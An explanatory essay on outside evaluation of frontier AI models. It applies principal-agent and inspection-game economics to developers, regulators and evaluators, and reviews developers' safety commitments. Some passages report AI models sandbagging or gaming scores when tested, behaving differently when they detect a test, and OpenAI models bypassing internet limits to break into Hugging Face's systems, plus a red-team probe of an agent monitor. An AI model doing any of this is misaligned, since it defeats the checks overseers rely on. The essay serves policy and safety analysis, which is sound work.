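# Third-party evaluation of AI models: commitment problems and noisy safety tests

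## Developers, regulators and evaluators: who examines whom

In a third-party evaluation, a body outside an AI company examines the company or one of its models. Most of these evaluations concern frontier models, the most capable ones at a given time. Evaluators try to find out whether such a model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a network, whether it misleads the people in charge of it, and whether the company's safeguards work. Companies run similar tests themselves, but outsiders repeat or check the work, partly because they doubt a company's report on itself and partly because the company wants them to trust its results.

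In 2026, SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do in biology, was to evaluate OpenAI's new model, Astra, before its release. The two agreed on five business days, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators' working conditions, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. SecureBio reduced the scope of its assessment and ultimately got four days. Customers can learn the length of the evaluation from SecureBio's disclosure, but not whether four days were enough or how carefully OpenAI's own staff had examined the model.

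More time can change what the evaluator finds and what the developer does about it. For a later version, SecureBio had access from October 26 and delivered its final report on November 13, four days before the public release. The main finding in SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) was that an early variant, run without the separate filters for biological content, rarely refused requests on a test about evading screening. After SecureBio told OpenAI, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused all of them. The gap was in a second line of defence, since the variants with full production safeguards had refused throughout.

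### What each party knows, wants and can do

The developer trains the model and decides whether to release it. It knows far more than anyone else about how the model behaved in internal tests and what its staff use it for. It also has a conflict of interest. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes companies that compete on capability, speed and market position while judging for themselves when their systems are too risky to release. It also describes pressure on internal safety teams to narrow their scope or sign off early. An earlier article, *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (Chivers, 2025), relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had cut the time it allowed for safety tests from months to days.

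Developers also choose who else gets access to their models and in what form, as *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes. Researchers who probe models risk losing that access or facing legal threats.

A regulator is a public body that can demand information, impose penalties or delay a release where the law allows. It wants to prevent accidents, but it usually has other goals too. President Trump, for example, called off the signing of a first executive order on AI testing because he did not want to slow innovation. The order he signed in June 2026 asked companies to give the government access voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that neither side has to publish the results of these reviews or say whether a company took part. The public may therefore know as little about the government's examination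 as about the developer's. Illinois has passed a law requiring large developers to hire an outside auditor every year, but most outside examination still depends on the developer's consent.

A third-party evaluator can examine only what its access allows. It brings its own methods and often has experience with several companies, which no single developer has. It wants to be right and known for it, but it also wants companies to invite it back. NPR reports that METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, has disclosed that it has a reason to stay on good terms with companies because it works with their unreleased models and uses their products for free. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power". An evaluator can write a report but cannot stop a release, and it may not fully control what it publishes. When METR (2026) tested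 OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published post. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes such reviews as checks on confidentiality and factual accuracy.

### Principals, agents and promises

Economists call it a principal-agent relationship when one party, the principal, wants something done and another, the agent, does it, but the principal cannot fully watch the work. A regulator that requires biosecurity tests is a principal, and the developer that runs them is its agent. The principal may hire a supervisor to watch the agent, which economists call delegated monitoring. The evaluator is usually this supervisor. It has its own pay and duties, so its interests may differ from those of the regulator and the developer.

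The same organisation can hold different roles depending on who is relying on whom.

| Principal | Agent | Supervisor | What the principal wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Developer | Evaluator | The developer obeys a safety rule |
| Public and customers | Developer | Evaluator | The developer keeps its promise to examine models before release |
| Developer's board | Developer's staff | Evaluator | Staff follow the company's safety policy |
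| Regulator or public | Evaluator | Body that accredits evaluators | The evaluator tests hard and reports honestly |

The public and customers can be the principal without any law. A developer publishes a safety framework, a document setting out how it will keep the risks of its models acceptable, and people use it to decide whether to buy, invest or object. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) point out in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* that the people who carry out such a framework have information about it that almost everyone else lacks, including the company's own senior managers and directors. A board can therefore be a principal too. For cases where the evaluator is the agent, Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw an evaluator's accreditation.

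A principal, such as a regulator, can lack two kinds of knowledge about an agent, such as a developer. Hidden action is something the agent does, or fails to do, out of the principal's sight. For example, a developer may report that its staff spent three weeks trying to get dangerous biological information out of a model, but no outsider can tell whether they tried hard. Private information is something the agent knows and the principal does not. For example, a developer may have seen a model write working attack code in an early test without the regulator hearing about it. Private information can damage careful companies as well as the public. Brundage and colleagues argue that responsible developers spend more on safety while less cautious ones can make similar claims at lower cost, so a buyer who cannot tell them apart has little reason to pay extra for safety.

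Commitment is the ability to bind oneself now to an act that one may later want to avoid. A party without that ability has a commitment problem. For example, a developer might win customers in January by promising to test its next model for a month. In June, with the model finished and a rival about to launch, it would rather ship than spend a month testing. The developer may have been sincere in January, but its incentives changed once the customers had signed and the model was ready. Customers who foresee this will discount the promise from the start, which hurts a developer that wants to be believed.

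Regulators have the same trouble following through on threats to inspect. An agency announces inspections to keep developers careful, but if it later thinks they have been careful, it would rather not spend staff time inspecting them. An outside evaluator might help in both cases, because the party that no longer wants to check would not be the one deciding whether to. But hiring an evaluator does little to make a developer's promise credible if the developer can later cancel the contract.

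### Right and wrong flags

So far this section has considered only whether a model is examined. A real test can also miss a dangerous model or flag a safe one. Suppose that evaluators test 100 models, of which 10 are dangerous, so the base rate is 10%. The test catches 80% of the dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of the safe ones.

| | Model dangerous (10 models) | Model safe (90 models) |
|---|---|---|
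| **Test flags the model** | Correct flag: 8 models. The probability is the detection rate, t = 0.8 | False positive: 9 models. The probability is f = 0.1 |
| **Test passes the model** | False negative: 2 models. The probability is 1 − t = 0.2 | Correct pass: 81 models. The probability is 1 − f = 0.9 |

The table applies equally well to companies if we replace "dangerous model" with "careless developer" and "safe model" with "careful developer". The counts are illustrative, as are the money figures in later examples, which are in millions of dollars.

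The rates t and f describe the test, given the truth about the model. Someone holding a result needs the reverse, the truth given the result, and for that the base rate matters a great deal. The test flags 17 models here and only 8 of them are dangerous, so a flag is right 47% of the time. With a base rate b, the share of flags that are right is

bt / (bt + (1 − b)f).

If half of the 100 models had been dangerous, the same test would have flagged 40 dangerous models and 5 safe ones, so 89% of the flagged models would have been dangerous. In the original example, passing the test lowers the probability that a model is dangerous from 10% to about 2.4%, because 2 of the 83 models that pass are dangerous.

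Tests usually return a score, or an estimate of how long a task a model can complete, and someone has to choose the cut-off at which a model counts as dangerous. Lowering the cut-off catches more dangerous models but also flags more safe ones, so t and f rise together. Scores can also understate or overstate what a model can do. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) lists models that underperform on purpose when they recognise a test, and models that exploit a shortcut in the scoring. Where capability is the danger, underperformance leads to false negatives and shortcuts lead to false positives.

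Some writing on compliance uses these terms the other way round. Homewood and colleagues call it a false positive when reviewers wrongly judge a company compliant, because they treat a finding of compliance as the positive result. That error is a false negative in the table above. So when they warn that a reviewer's conflict of interest may produce false positives, they mean undeserved passes. In what follows, a positive is always a flag.

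### Three kinds of outside work

"Third-party evaluation" refers to several jobs that differ in what the outsider examines. The most familiar is testing a model. The developer gives the evaluator access, usually through an API (a channel for sending requests to the model and receiving its answers), and the evaluator runs tests of its own choosing. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR received the final version, a version with the safeguards removed, and a view of the model's raw written reasoning. Such a test gives evidence about private information, in this case what the model can do, but much less about how careful the developer was, because a careless company can produce a harmless model by luck.

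Other outsiders check the developer's own tests. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, calls this confirmation. It includes re-running important tests, reviewing their design, and reviewing the whole argument from the results to the conclusion that a model is safe. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model whose parameters anyone can download, OpenAI trained it towards misuse to see how dangerous it could become. Few outside groups could have repeated an experiment of that size, so OpenAI instead had outside groups review the methods and results over several weeks, and changed the final procedure in response. METR (2026) did a similar review of the part of an Anthropic risk report that dealt with models automating research. As the Frontier Model Forum concedes, reviewing a design on paper will not catch a mistake that appears only when someone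 runs the test.

An audit of practices covers the company as well as its models. Brundage and colleagues define it as using deep access to non-public information to check a developer's safety and security claims and to measure its systems and practices against relevant standards. The choice of standard matters because a company could follow its own safety framework even if the framework is poor. Homewood and colleagues treat compliance with the framework and the framework's quality as separate questions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* was a pilot of this broader kind of audit and covered the risks from AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

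Audits of a developer's practices can detect hidden action that a test just before release cannot. During internal testing in 2026, OpenAI models bypassed limits on their internet access and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) use the case in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* to argue that evaluators should work inside the company with access like an employee's. In the first trial of this approach, in March 2026, one METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. METR and Redwood Research, both nonprofits, later spent six days on site at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face incident, but could not query the model involved.

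Andrew Freedman, who runs the nonprofit Fathom, told NPR that he estimates only a few dozen organisations in the world do third-party evaluation of AI models. They include METR, SecureBio and Apollo Research. Government institutes in Britain and the United States also test models before release. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that the consulting firm Accenture would place evaluators inside the company, although Accenture also promotes Anthropic's tools to businesses. In November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, the blogger thezvi reported in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Thezvi thought they were good choices but said the terms fell short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive had pledged.

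## Why a developer may not keep a promise to examine its own models

Even a careful, honest developer can have a commitment problem over testing if the examination costs it even slightly more than the developer itself gains from it.

### When looking pays

Suppose a developer has finished a model that is dangerous with probability p. If the developer releases a dangerous model, it will lose L through lawsuits, lost customers and repairs. It can examine the model first at a cost of e, which covers staff time, computing power and lost days. Assume for now that the examination is always accurate. If the developer finds a danger, it delays the release and fixes the model, which costs D but avoids the loss L.

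A developer that does not look expects to lose pL. One that looks pays e for certain and D with probability p, so it expects to lose e + pD. It is better off looking only if

p(L − D) ≥ e.

The left side is the value of the information to the developer. Examining the model changes what the developer does only if the model is dangerous, in which case it saves the developer L − D.

Let p = 0.05, L = 200, D = 50 and e = 9. The examination saves the developer 150 in one case out of twenty, or 7.5 on average. It costs 9, so the developer does not examine the model. The decision is close, since the developer would examine the model if the chance of danger were 6%, or if its own loss from an incident were 230.

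Suppose also that customers would pay 10 more in total for a model if they were sure the developer would examine it. They sign their contracts in January and the model is ready in June.

| | Extra payment | Examination and expected delay | Expected loss from an incident | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers doubt the promise and the developer does not look | 0 | 0 | −10 | −10 |
| Customers believe the promise and the developer keeps it | +10 | −11.5 | 0 | −1.5 |
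| Customers believe the promise and the developer breaks it | +10 | 0 | −10 | 0 |

Once customers have paid, the developer gains 1.5 by breaking its promise. Customers can work this out in January, so they do not pay, and the developer ends up with −10. If it could commit in January to keeping the promise, it would get −1.5, which is 8.5 better.

The developer would keep its promise if skipping the examination cost it more than 1.5, and handing the examination to an outsider is one possible way to arrange this. But the developer will want to bind itself only if being believed is worth more than the shortfall, e − p(L − D), which is 1.5 here. If customers who believed the promise would pay only 1 extra, the developer would rather not make it.

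### Externalities, missing tests and lies

An externality is a harm that falls on people other than the party causing it. Suppose a dangerous release does 2,000 of harm in total, of which the developer bears 200. The examination is then worth 0.05 × (2,000 − 50) = 97.5 to society but 7.5 to the developer. The difference of 90 comes from harm to others.

If customers believe the developer's promise, it can earn something for preventing part of that harm. Customers who will pay 10 to avoid a 5% risk are protecting themselves against about 200 of the damage. The other 1,600 falls on people who buy nothing from the developer and so cannot reward it for being careful. If the examination cost 30 instead of 9, society would still want it, but the developer would need another 22.5 to break even and customers would offer only 10, so it would not commit to the examination even if it could. Only a rule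 or a payment from someone else would get the examination done.

Sometimes a developer cannot run a test it has promised, even under contract, because nobody knows how. For example, Gallagher reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that OpenAI says it has no robust way to evaluate whether a model can act on its own over long periods.

Lying is distinct from the commitment problem. A developer lies if it promises an examination it never means to run, or if it tells customers in June that it ran one when it did not. The commitment problem also affects sincere promises, so it can arise before anyone has said anything false. Catching a lie requires evidence about what happened, whereas solving the commitment problem requires changing the developer's incentives in June. The two problems often occur together because a developer that skips a promised test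 has a motive to hide it.

### Running the test, running it properly and acting on it

A developer that promises to examine a model is promising to run the test, run it properly and act on the result. It can keep any one of these promises and break another.

Outsiders can often see whether a developer ran a test, because it publishes a score, but they cannot see how much effort its staff put in, a problem known as hidden action. Suppose catching every dangerous model is worth 7.5 to the developer and a full examination costs 9, so the developer refuses to pay for it. The developer would still run a cursory check that costs 2 and catches 40% of dangerous models, because that check is worth 40% of 7.5, or 3. Customers would see a test and a report in either case, so they could not tell which one the developer had run.

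Whether a developer acts on the result of an examination depends on how the cost of delay, D, compares with the loss from releasing a dangerous model, L. If D is 50 and L is 200, a developer that finds a danger will fix it without anyone forcing it to. But if a rival is about to launch and this raises D to 250, the developer would rather release a model it knows to be dangerous and lose 200 than delay and lose 250. Since an examination would not change its decision, the developer has no reason of its own to examine the model.

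Binding the developer to act on what it finds, but not to test properly, can make this worse. Suppose it must delay whenever it finds a danger, and delay loses it 250. The expected value to the developer of finding out is then p(L − D) = 0.05 × (200 − 250) = −2.5, so it is better off not knowing. A strict rule about how to respond to a bad result therefore gives staff a reason to test less thoroughly, unless something also requires them to test properly.

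### How liability can discourage looking

Making developers pay for the harm they cause could help, because it raises L. Tort law, under which injured people sue for compensation, already does this to some extent. But Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), argues that tort law can also discourage developers from investigating risks and disclosing what they find.

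A company that discovers a danger in its own product may damage its reputation and attract scrutiny, so it has some reason not to look even if nobody sues.

The risk of lawsuits gives a developer more reason not to examine its own models. An injured person has to show that the product caused the harm, and the company's own tests may supply the proof. The tests may also show that the company knew about the risk, which exposes it to punitive damages (money a court awards as punishment on top of compensation). A company that never ran the tests has fewer documents for the other side's lawyers to use.

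Testing can help a defendant too. Under the law of negligence, a company is liable only if it failed to take reasonable care, and a record of testing is evidence of care. In its answer to *Raine v. OpenAI*, a lawsuit over GPT-4o, OpenAI told the court that the model had passed thorough testing, including tests related to users' mental health. So Ramakrishnan's conclusion depends on the record hurting the company more than it helps. He thinks this is more likely in AI than in other industries, because regulators of cars, chemicals and consumer goods can penalise companies that do not test or disclose, and AI developers face no comparable regime.

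Strict liability, which makes a company pay however careful it was, would at best solve part of the problem. Evidence that the company knew of a risk would still increase the damages, and evidence that its model caused the harm would cost it even more than under negligence. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights, the numbers that allow anyone to run it. If it did, the victims of a cyberattack would struggle to prove that the attacker had used that model. If the developer instead provided access through its own servers, it could keep logs. The riskier release therefore leaves less evidence. Under negligence, the developer must at least weigh this advantage against the chance that a jury will find the release careless.

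The earlier example shows both effects. Suppose liability raises L from 200 to 240. The examination is now worth 9.5 to the developer and costs 9, so the developer examines the model. But if the record of the examination adds 1 to the damages the developer expects to pay, the cost rises to 10 and the developer no longer examines the model.

Liability also gives a developer less reason to be careful when the possible damage exceeds its assets. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer with assets of $5 billion and a possible catastrophe that would do $200 billion of damage. A $10 million safety programme would leave a 1% risk of catastrophe, and a $50 million programme would leave 0.5%. The better programme therefore reduces the expected damage by $1 billion for an extra $40 million. But the developer can lose only its $5 billion, so under strict liability the better programme reduces its own expected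 loss by just $25 million, and it chooses the cheaper programme. Ramakrishnan thinks a negligence rule gives a somewhat stronger incentive, because extra care might persuade a jury that the company owes nothing.

A company that already expects a ruinous judgment may take more risks, because it has little left to lose and a profitable gamble might save it. Ramakrishnan worries that an AI developer in this position would race faster.

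He bases this argument on incentives, supported by experience with toxic substances, and has no count of the tests that AI developers skipped because of lawsuits. He also warns against treating the companies as purely self-interested. But he has become more pessimistic about liability. In 2024 he wrote that regulating AI by direct command might be premature and that the law should build on tort instead. Because dangerous capabilities have begun to appear, he now wants the law to require developers to investigate risks and to let independent parties check that they do.

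### When the developer thinks its model is safe

Developers may also skip tests because they sincerely believe their models are safer than other people think. A developer that puts the chance of danger at 2% instead of 5% would value the examination in the example at 3 instead of 7.5. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) builds an economic theory of AI release around this kind of disagreement.

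In one theory, a developer can release an AI system to everyone straight away or try it on a limited group first. A larger trial is more likely to reveal how harmful the system is, but it also does more harm if the system is bad. After the trial, the developer either releases the system fully or withdraws it. The developer bears at most a small share of the harm to others and is more optimistic about that harm than society is. The theory compares the developer's choices with those of a planner who counts the harm to everyone.

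The developer skips the trial if the price a user will pay exceeds its own expected share of the harm from that user, whereas the planner skips it only if the user's benefit exceeds the expected harm to everybody. For example, suppose each additional user gains $10 but imposes an expected harm of 2 cents on each of 1,000 households, or $20 in total. A developer that suffers as much as one household compares $10 with 2 cents and releases the system to everyone. The planner compares $10 with about $20 and holds a trial.

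When both the developer and the planner would hold a trial, the planner's trial has fewer users because the planner also counts the harm done during it. Overall, the planner tests in more cases but on fewer people each time. Companies sometimes describe a wide release as the way to learn about a system's risks, but on this analysis it can be the wrong way.

Charging the developer afterwards for all the harm it caused would correct its choices if it agreed with society about the risks and could pay in full. But an optimistic developer expects to pay little, and one with limited liability ignores any harm beyond the limit. A tax set in advance would have to be adjusted to the developer's beliefs, which a regulator cannot observe, so the developer could lower its tax by pretending to be more worried than it was.

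Requiring approval only for the later, full release would not be enough either, because the developer could release the system to everyone before the regulator had any results to review. Guerreiro and colleagues find that achieving the planner's outcome requires both a limit on the first release and a later approval that depends on the trial's results. If nobody can reverse a release, those results cannot affect any later decision, so the best policy is to allow or forbid the release at the start.

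These results concern externalities and disagreement, so the developer in this theory would test too little even if everyone believed its promises. The theory also assumes that everyone sees the results of a trial, so it does not cover Ramakrishnan's worry that a developer might avoid producing evidence or keep it private.

### What developers did with their promises

In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined in 2024. One was to red-team models, which means having testers try to make them misbehave. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) broke the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and scored each company using public evidence from the companies up to the end of 2024. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The average was a little over half.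 Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that their red-teaming had covered every kind of risk on the White House's list. On protecting model weights from theft, 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

A zero in this study means that the researchers did not find enough public evidence, so it does not prove that a company broke its promise. The companies had mostly not promised to publish what they did, and they have good reasons to keep some security measures secret. On the other hand, companies that make no audio or video models received full marks for labelling AI-generated audio and video. The scores are best read as a measure of what an outsider could confirm. The commitments did badly on that measure, and the White House had created no way to monitor them.

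Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was more demanding. It listed capabilities that would trigger specific safeguards, and the company promised to pause development if it could not put them in place. In February 2026 Anthropic published a third version without the commitment to pause. According to Gallagher, who writes about the findings of the Midas Project, which tracks changes in AI companies' safety policies, people at Anthropic gave two reasons. Jared Kaplan, its chief scientist, told TIME that the company could not make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", though he did not think this pressure had led Anthropic to make unreasonable judgements.

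Kaplan's reason is about D, since a developer loses more by pausing when its rivals keep going. Karnofsky's is the effect described above, in which a burdensome duty to act on bad results makes people reluctant to find any. Both are reasonable concerns for a company, but they applied to the old policy from the start. Customers or governments who relied on the promise to pause learned that it would last only until the company changed its mind, though Anthropic did at least make the change openly.

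xAI is the clearest case of a company setting a numerical limit and then releasing a model that exceeded it. xAI's draft *Risk Management Framework* (February 2025) promised an updated version within three months, which arrived after six. In the *Risk Management Framework* of August 2025, xAI wrote that it would release a model only if its dishonesty rate was below one in two on MASK. This benchmark compares a model's answer to a neutral question with its answer under pressure to lie. About a week later the company released Grok Code Fast 1, which had a rate of 71.9%.

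xAI's explanation, as Gallagher reports it, was that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. Yet in the *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025), xAI acknowledged that people could also use it as a general-purpose chat model. Another model, Grok 4 Fast, scored 47% when it reasoned before answering and 63% when it did not, according to Microsoft's *Grok 4 Fast Reasoning*, a catalogue page for customers. So it passed in one mode and failed in the other.

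xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (December 2025) still included the threshold. In the June 2026 version, xAI no longer promises to act on a particular score and makes release depend on an overall judgement that the risks are "acceptable". The company has kept its promise to run a test, since "MASK-Rectified", a form of the original test, appears in the contents of SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card*, which covers a later model in the Grok series.

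There is a fair case for dropping this threshold. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* argues that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic risk. A company should not have to keep using a bad measure forever. But outsiders could check whether 71.9% was below 50%, and they have no similar way to check whether a company's own judgement of "acceptable" is right.

Disputes over wording can also keep a promise from being carried out. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model to reach the "High" level for cybersecurity under its own safety framework. Gallagher reports that this should have triggered safeguards against misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour that departs from what the developer intends. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant the safeguards only for models that could also act on their own over long periods. Two outside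 commentators, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, found no ambiguity. No independent body was responsible for settling the dispute before release.

Google had a similar dispute that month over whether it needed to test again. It had promised to repeat its evaluations after any material increase in performance, and its updated Deep Think system scored 84.6% on a reasoning benchmark where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. When the Midas Project asked about new risk evaluations, Google first replied that the older ones applied, then added that it had run further tests and found the system safe to launch. The public could not tell what those tests involved.

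### Whether reputation is enough

A fair objection is that developers already examine their models a great deal and publish long reports, usually called system cards or model cards, with each major release. They also sell to the same customers year after year, which gives them a commercial reason to catch serious faults.

There is good evidence that developers sometimes hold back a model while they study its risks. In April 2026, Anthropic gave only a limited group access to its Claude Mythos model, under the name Project Glasswing, to learn about the risks before a wider release. Guerreiro and colleagues recall that when they first presented their theory, people often found such restraint implausible. Even xAI measured Grok Code Fast 1 against a limit that the model failed to meet.

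The market rewards some kinds of testing much more than others. Customers notice within days if a coding model writes bad code, so developers measure coding ability carefully whether or not they have promised to. Wang and colleagues found that all 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, which they attributed to market forces, while only two could show red-teaming across all the listed risks. SpaceXAI describes the primary purpose of its *Grok 4.6 Model Card* as detailing what the model can do and where it is most useful, although the card also covers safety. The length of a model card is therefore weak evidence of how hard a company looked for danger.

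Repeated dealings could still be enough to make the developer keep its promise. In the example, breaking the promise gains the developer 1.5 now, but if customers find out and stop believing it, it loses 8.5 on every later model. If the developer considers only one later model, it keeps its promise when the chance of discovery is above about 18%. Suppose instead that customers learn of a skipped examination only when there is an incident, which happens 5% of the time. The expected loss is then about 0.4 per later model, so the developer keeps its promise only if it cares about at least four later models.

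An established company may be able to meet this requirement. Doing so becomes harder if a rival's launch makes it more tempting to skip testing, if the company is short of money, or if customers cannot trace an incident to a skipped test. Concern for its reputation also gives a company more reason to run a cursory check than a thorough one, because a company that ran some test can usually say that it looked.

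The commitment problem therefore matters most for rare but serious failures that would hurt a developer's customers and that a good test could find at moderate cost. For example, a weakness might let an attacker take over the software agents a bank has bought. The bank would pay for a thorough examination but cannot easily tell whether it got one.

If someone started a pandemic with a model's help, most of the victims would be strangers to the developer, and the damage could far exceed the developer's assets. A developer might not want to commit to testing for this risk at all, so making its promises more believable would do little without a legal duty to test. Even a developer that kept all its promises could miss the danger of losing control over an AI system, because a model may behave differently when it detects a test.

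## What is lost when the inspector cannot commit to inspect

A regulator's threat to inspect can fail for much the same reason as a developer's promise to test. Once developers are careful, the regulator would rather save the cost of inspections, but if it stops inspecting, developers benefit from being careless. Game theorists call this situation an inspection game.

### The inspection game

Suppose a developer saves c = 10 by skipping the care a safety rule requires. An inspection costs the inspector m = 2 and detects carelessness with probability t = 0.8. When it does, the developer pays a penalty of F = 100 and the inspector gains R = 50, the value of the harm prevented. Assume for now that inspections never flag a careful developer. Each side chooses without seeing the other's choice.

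| | Inspector inspects | Inspector does not inspect |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer is careful** | Developer 0, inspector −2 | Developer 0, inspector 0 |
| **Developer is careless** | Developer −70, inspector +38 | Developer +10, inspector 0 |

A careless developer that faces an inspection saves 10 but expects to pay 80. The inspector expects to gain 40 from that inspection and pays 2 to carry it out. The inspector's figures include only what an inspection adds, so they are zero when it does not inspect.

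In every cell, one side would do better by switching. If developers are careful, the inspector stops inspecting. Developers then become careless, so inspecting becomes worthwhile again, and developers go back to being careful. The only stable outcome is a mixed equilibrium, in which each side randomizes with probabilities that give the other no reason to change.

A developer has nothing to gain or lose from carelessness when the saving equals the expected penalty. This happens when the probability of an inspection is

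c / (tF) = 10 / 80 = 12.5%.

The inspector has nothing to gain or lose from inspecting when the cost equals the expected gain. This happens when the probability of carelessness is

m / (tR) = 2 / 40 = 5%.

The 5% could mean that one developer in twenty is careless, or that each developer is careless with one model in twenty, so nobody has to choose at random. If carelessness rose to 8%, an inspection would gain the inspector 3.2 on average and cost 2, so the inspector would inspect more. If carelessness fell to 3%, the average gain would be only 1.2, and the inspector would inspect less.

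### What commitment adds

Now suppose the inspector can bind itself to inspect 13% of models. A careless developer saves 10 but expects to pay 0.13 × 80 = 10.4, so every developer is careful.

Over 100 models, an inspector that cannot commit makes 12.5 inspections on average, which cost 25. Five of the models come from careless developers, and each of these has a 10% chance of being caught, so 4.5 get through and cause 225 in harm. The total cost is 250. With commitment, the inspector spends 26 on 13 inspections and there is no harm. Commitment saves 224 with almost the same number of inspections because developers know that the inspector will keep inspecting even if it never finds anything.

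A promise to inspect is awkward for a public body to make, because an inspector that succeeds will spend its budget year after year without catching anyone. Whoever approves the budget may reasonably question the spending.

Game theorists call this kind of commitment "inspector leadership". *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2016) builds on Michael Maschler's work to analyse an inspector with a limited number of visits, for example to sites that hold nuclear material. When the inspector can commit, the other party, which can count the visits, obeys the rules until the visits run out and then breaks them.

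In the smallest case, an inspector can inspect a developer in only one of two periods. Suppose the developer's penalty for a detected violation equals its gain from an undetected one, and the inspector loses half as much from a detected violation as from an undetected one. The inspector should then inspect in the first period with probability one third. If it can commit to this, the developer breaks the rules only in the second period, and only if the inspection has already happened, so the inspector's expected loss is one third of its loss from an undetected violation. If it cannot commit, the developer breaks the rules in the first period with probability two thirds, and the inspector's expected loss doubles. Even with commitment, a developer planning two releases in a year could wait until the year's only inspection had passed and then break the rules.

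A commitment to a probability is also hard to enforce. If an agency promises to inspect 13% of models and does not inspect a particular one, nobody can tell from that whether it broke its promise. Von Stengel's inspector solves this with a public randomising device, such as a roulette wheel. Ahmadzadeh (2026), in *Costly State Verification with Limited Commitment*, mentions that it is hard to prove in court that someone has broken a promise involving chance, and that political pressure can also make regulators go back on their plans. A reputation for keeping promises can help, especially if the regulator deals with many firms.

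Ahmadzadeh also finds a way for a regulator to make inspections believable without committing to them directly. In this theory, the regulator sets pollution limits for a firm whose technology it does not know. It commits that if it skips an inspection it should make, it will set a limit so strict that the firm would refuse to operate. Since the regulator wants the firm to operate, it gains nothing by skipping the inspection.

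A comparable rule for AI would bar the release of some models until someone had inspected them. A regulator that wanted those models on the market would then have to inspect them. The disadvantage is that the rule requires inspecting every such model instead of a random sample. In the example above, inspecting all 100 models would cost 200, which is better than 250 but much worse than 26.

### The paradox of penalties

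Raising the penalty F does not reduce carelessness, because F does not appear in the formula for it, m/(tR). If F doubles to 200, the inspection rate falls from 12.5% to 6.25% and carelessness stays at 5%. The larger penalty would deter developers if the inspector kept the old inspection rate, but the inspector cuts back once they behave well, until some are careless again. *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making* (Rauhut and Junker, 2009) traces this "paradox of penalties" to George Tsebelis.

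By the same logic, a rise in the cost of being careful would lead to more inspections but would not increase carelessness. Reducing carelessness requires changing the inspector's costs or gains. Either halving the cost of an inspection to 1 or doubling the inspector's gain from a catch would reduce carelessness to 2.5%. A test that caught every careless developer would reduce it to 4%.

The paradox has limits. If F is below 12.5, inspections can't deter anyone, because carelessness would be worthwhile even if inspection were certain. An inspector that can commit benefits from a larger penalty, because with F at 200 it needs to inspect only slightly more than 6.25% of models. And if the inspector keeps the fines, a larger F also raises R, so carelessness does fall.

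The same problem can arise when one AI system checks another during training. In *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a "solver" answers programming problems and an "auditor" decides whether to challenge the answers. A heavy penalty for wrong answers makes the solver more reliable, which gives the auditor less reason to check. Agarwal and colleagues use a separate program to adjust both sets of rewards during training. In their experiments with Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model, this reduced hallucinations on programming tasks by up to 52%. A regulator has much less control over its own rewards than people training AI systems have over an auditor's, because a regulator's rewards depend on its budget and the politicians it answers to.

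### A contract that makes auditing worthwhile

The inspection game takes the payoffs as fixed. In *Auditing Without Commitment*, Khalil (1997) asks what contract a principal should write if it knows that it will decide later whether to audit. For example, a buyer may not know whether a supplier's costs are high or low. A low-cost supplier can claim high costs to be paid more, and the buyer can pay for an audit to find out.

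A buyer that can commit to audits can either leave the low-cost supplier some extra profit for being honest, which economists call an information rent, or reduce that rent by ordering an inefficient quantity. Without commitment, the contract must also give the buyer a reason to audit. If no supplier ever lied, no audit would be worth its cost, so the buyer has to tolerate some lying.

In Khalil's solution, suppliers earn no information rent. The buyer orders more from a high-cost supplier than it would if it knew the costs, and it audits more often than it would with commitment. Larger orders require more frequent audits because a low-cost supplier that passes for a high-cost one keeps the cost difference on every unit, so it gains more from lying when the order is larger.

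*Contracting under Ex Post Moral Hazard and Non-Commitment* applies similar reasoning to insurance. An insurer that cannot commit to auditing claims should expect some policyholders to misreport their losses. Under its best contract, the insurer overpays for large losses and, on average, underpays for small ones.

In the inspection game, the inspector inspects at about the same rate whether or not it can commit. In Khalil's theory, an inspector that cannot commit audits more and still has to tolerate cheating. A high number of inspections is therefore poor evidence that a regulator has solved its commitment problem.

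### What people do in inspection experiments

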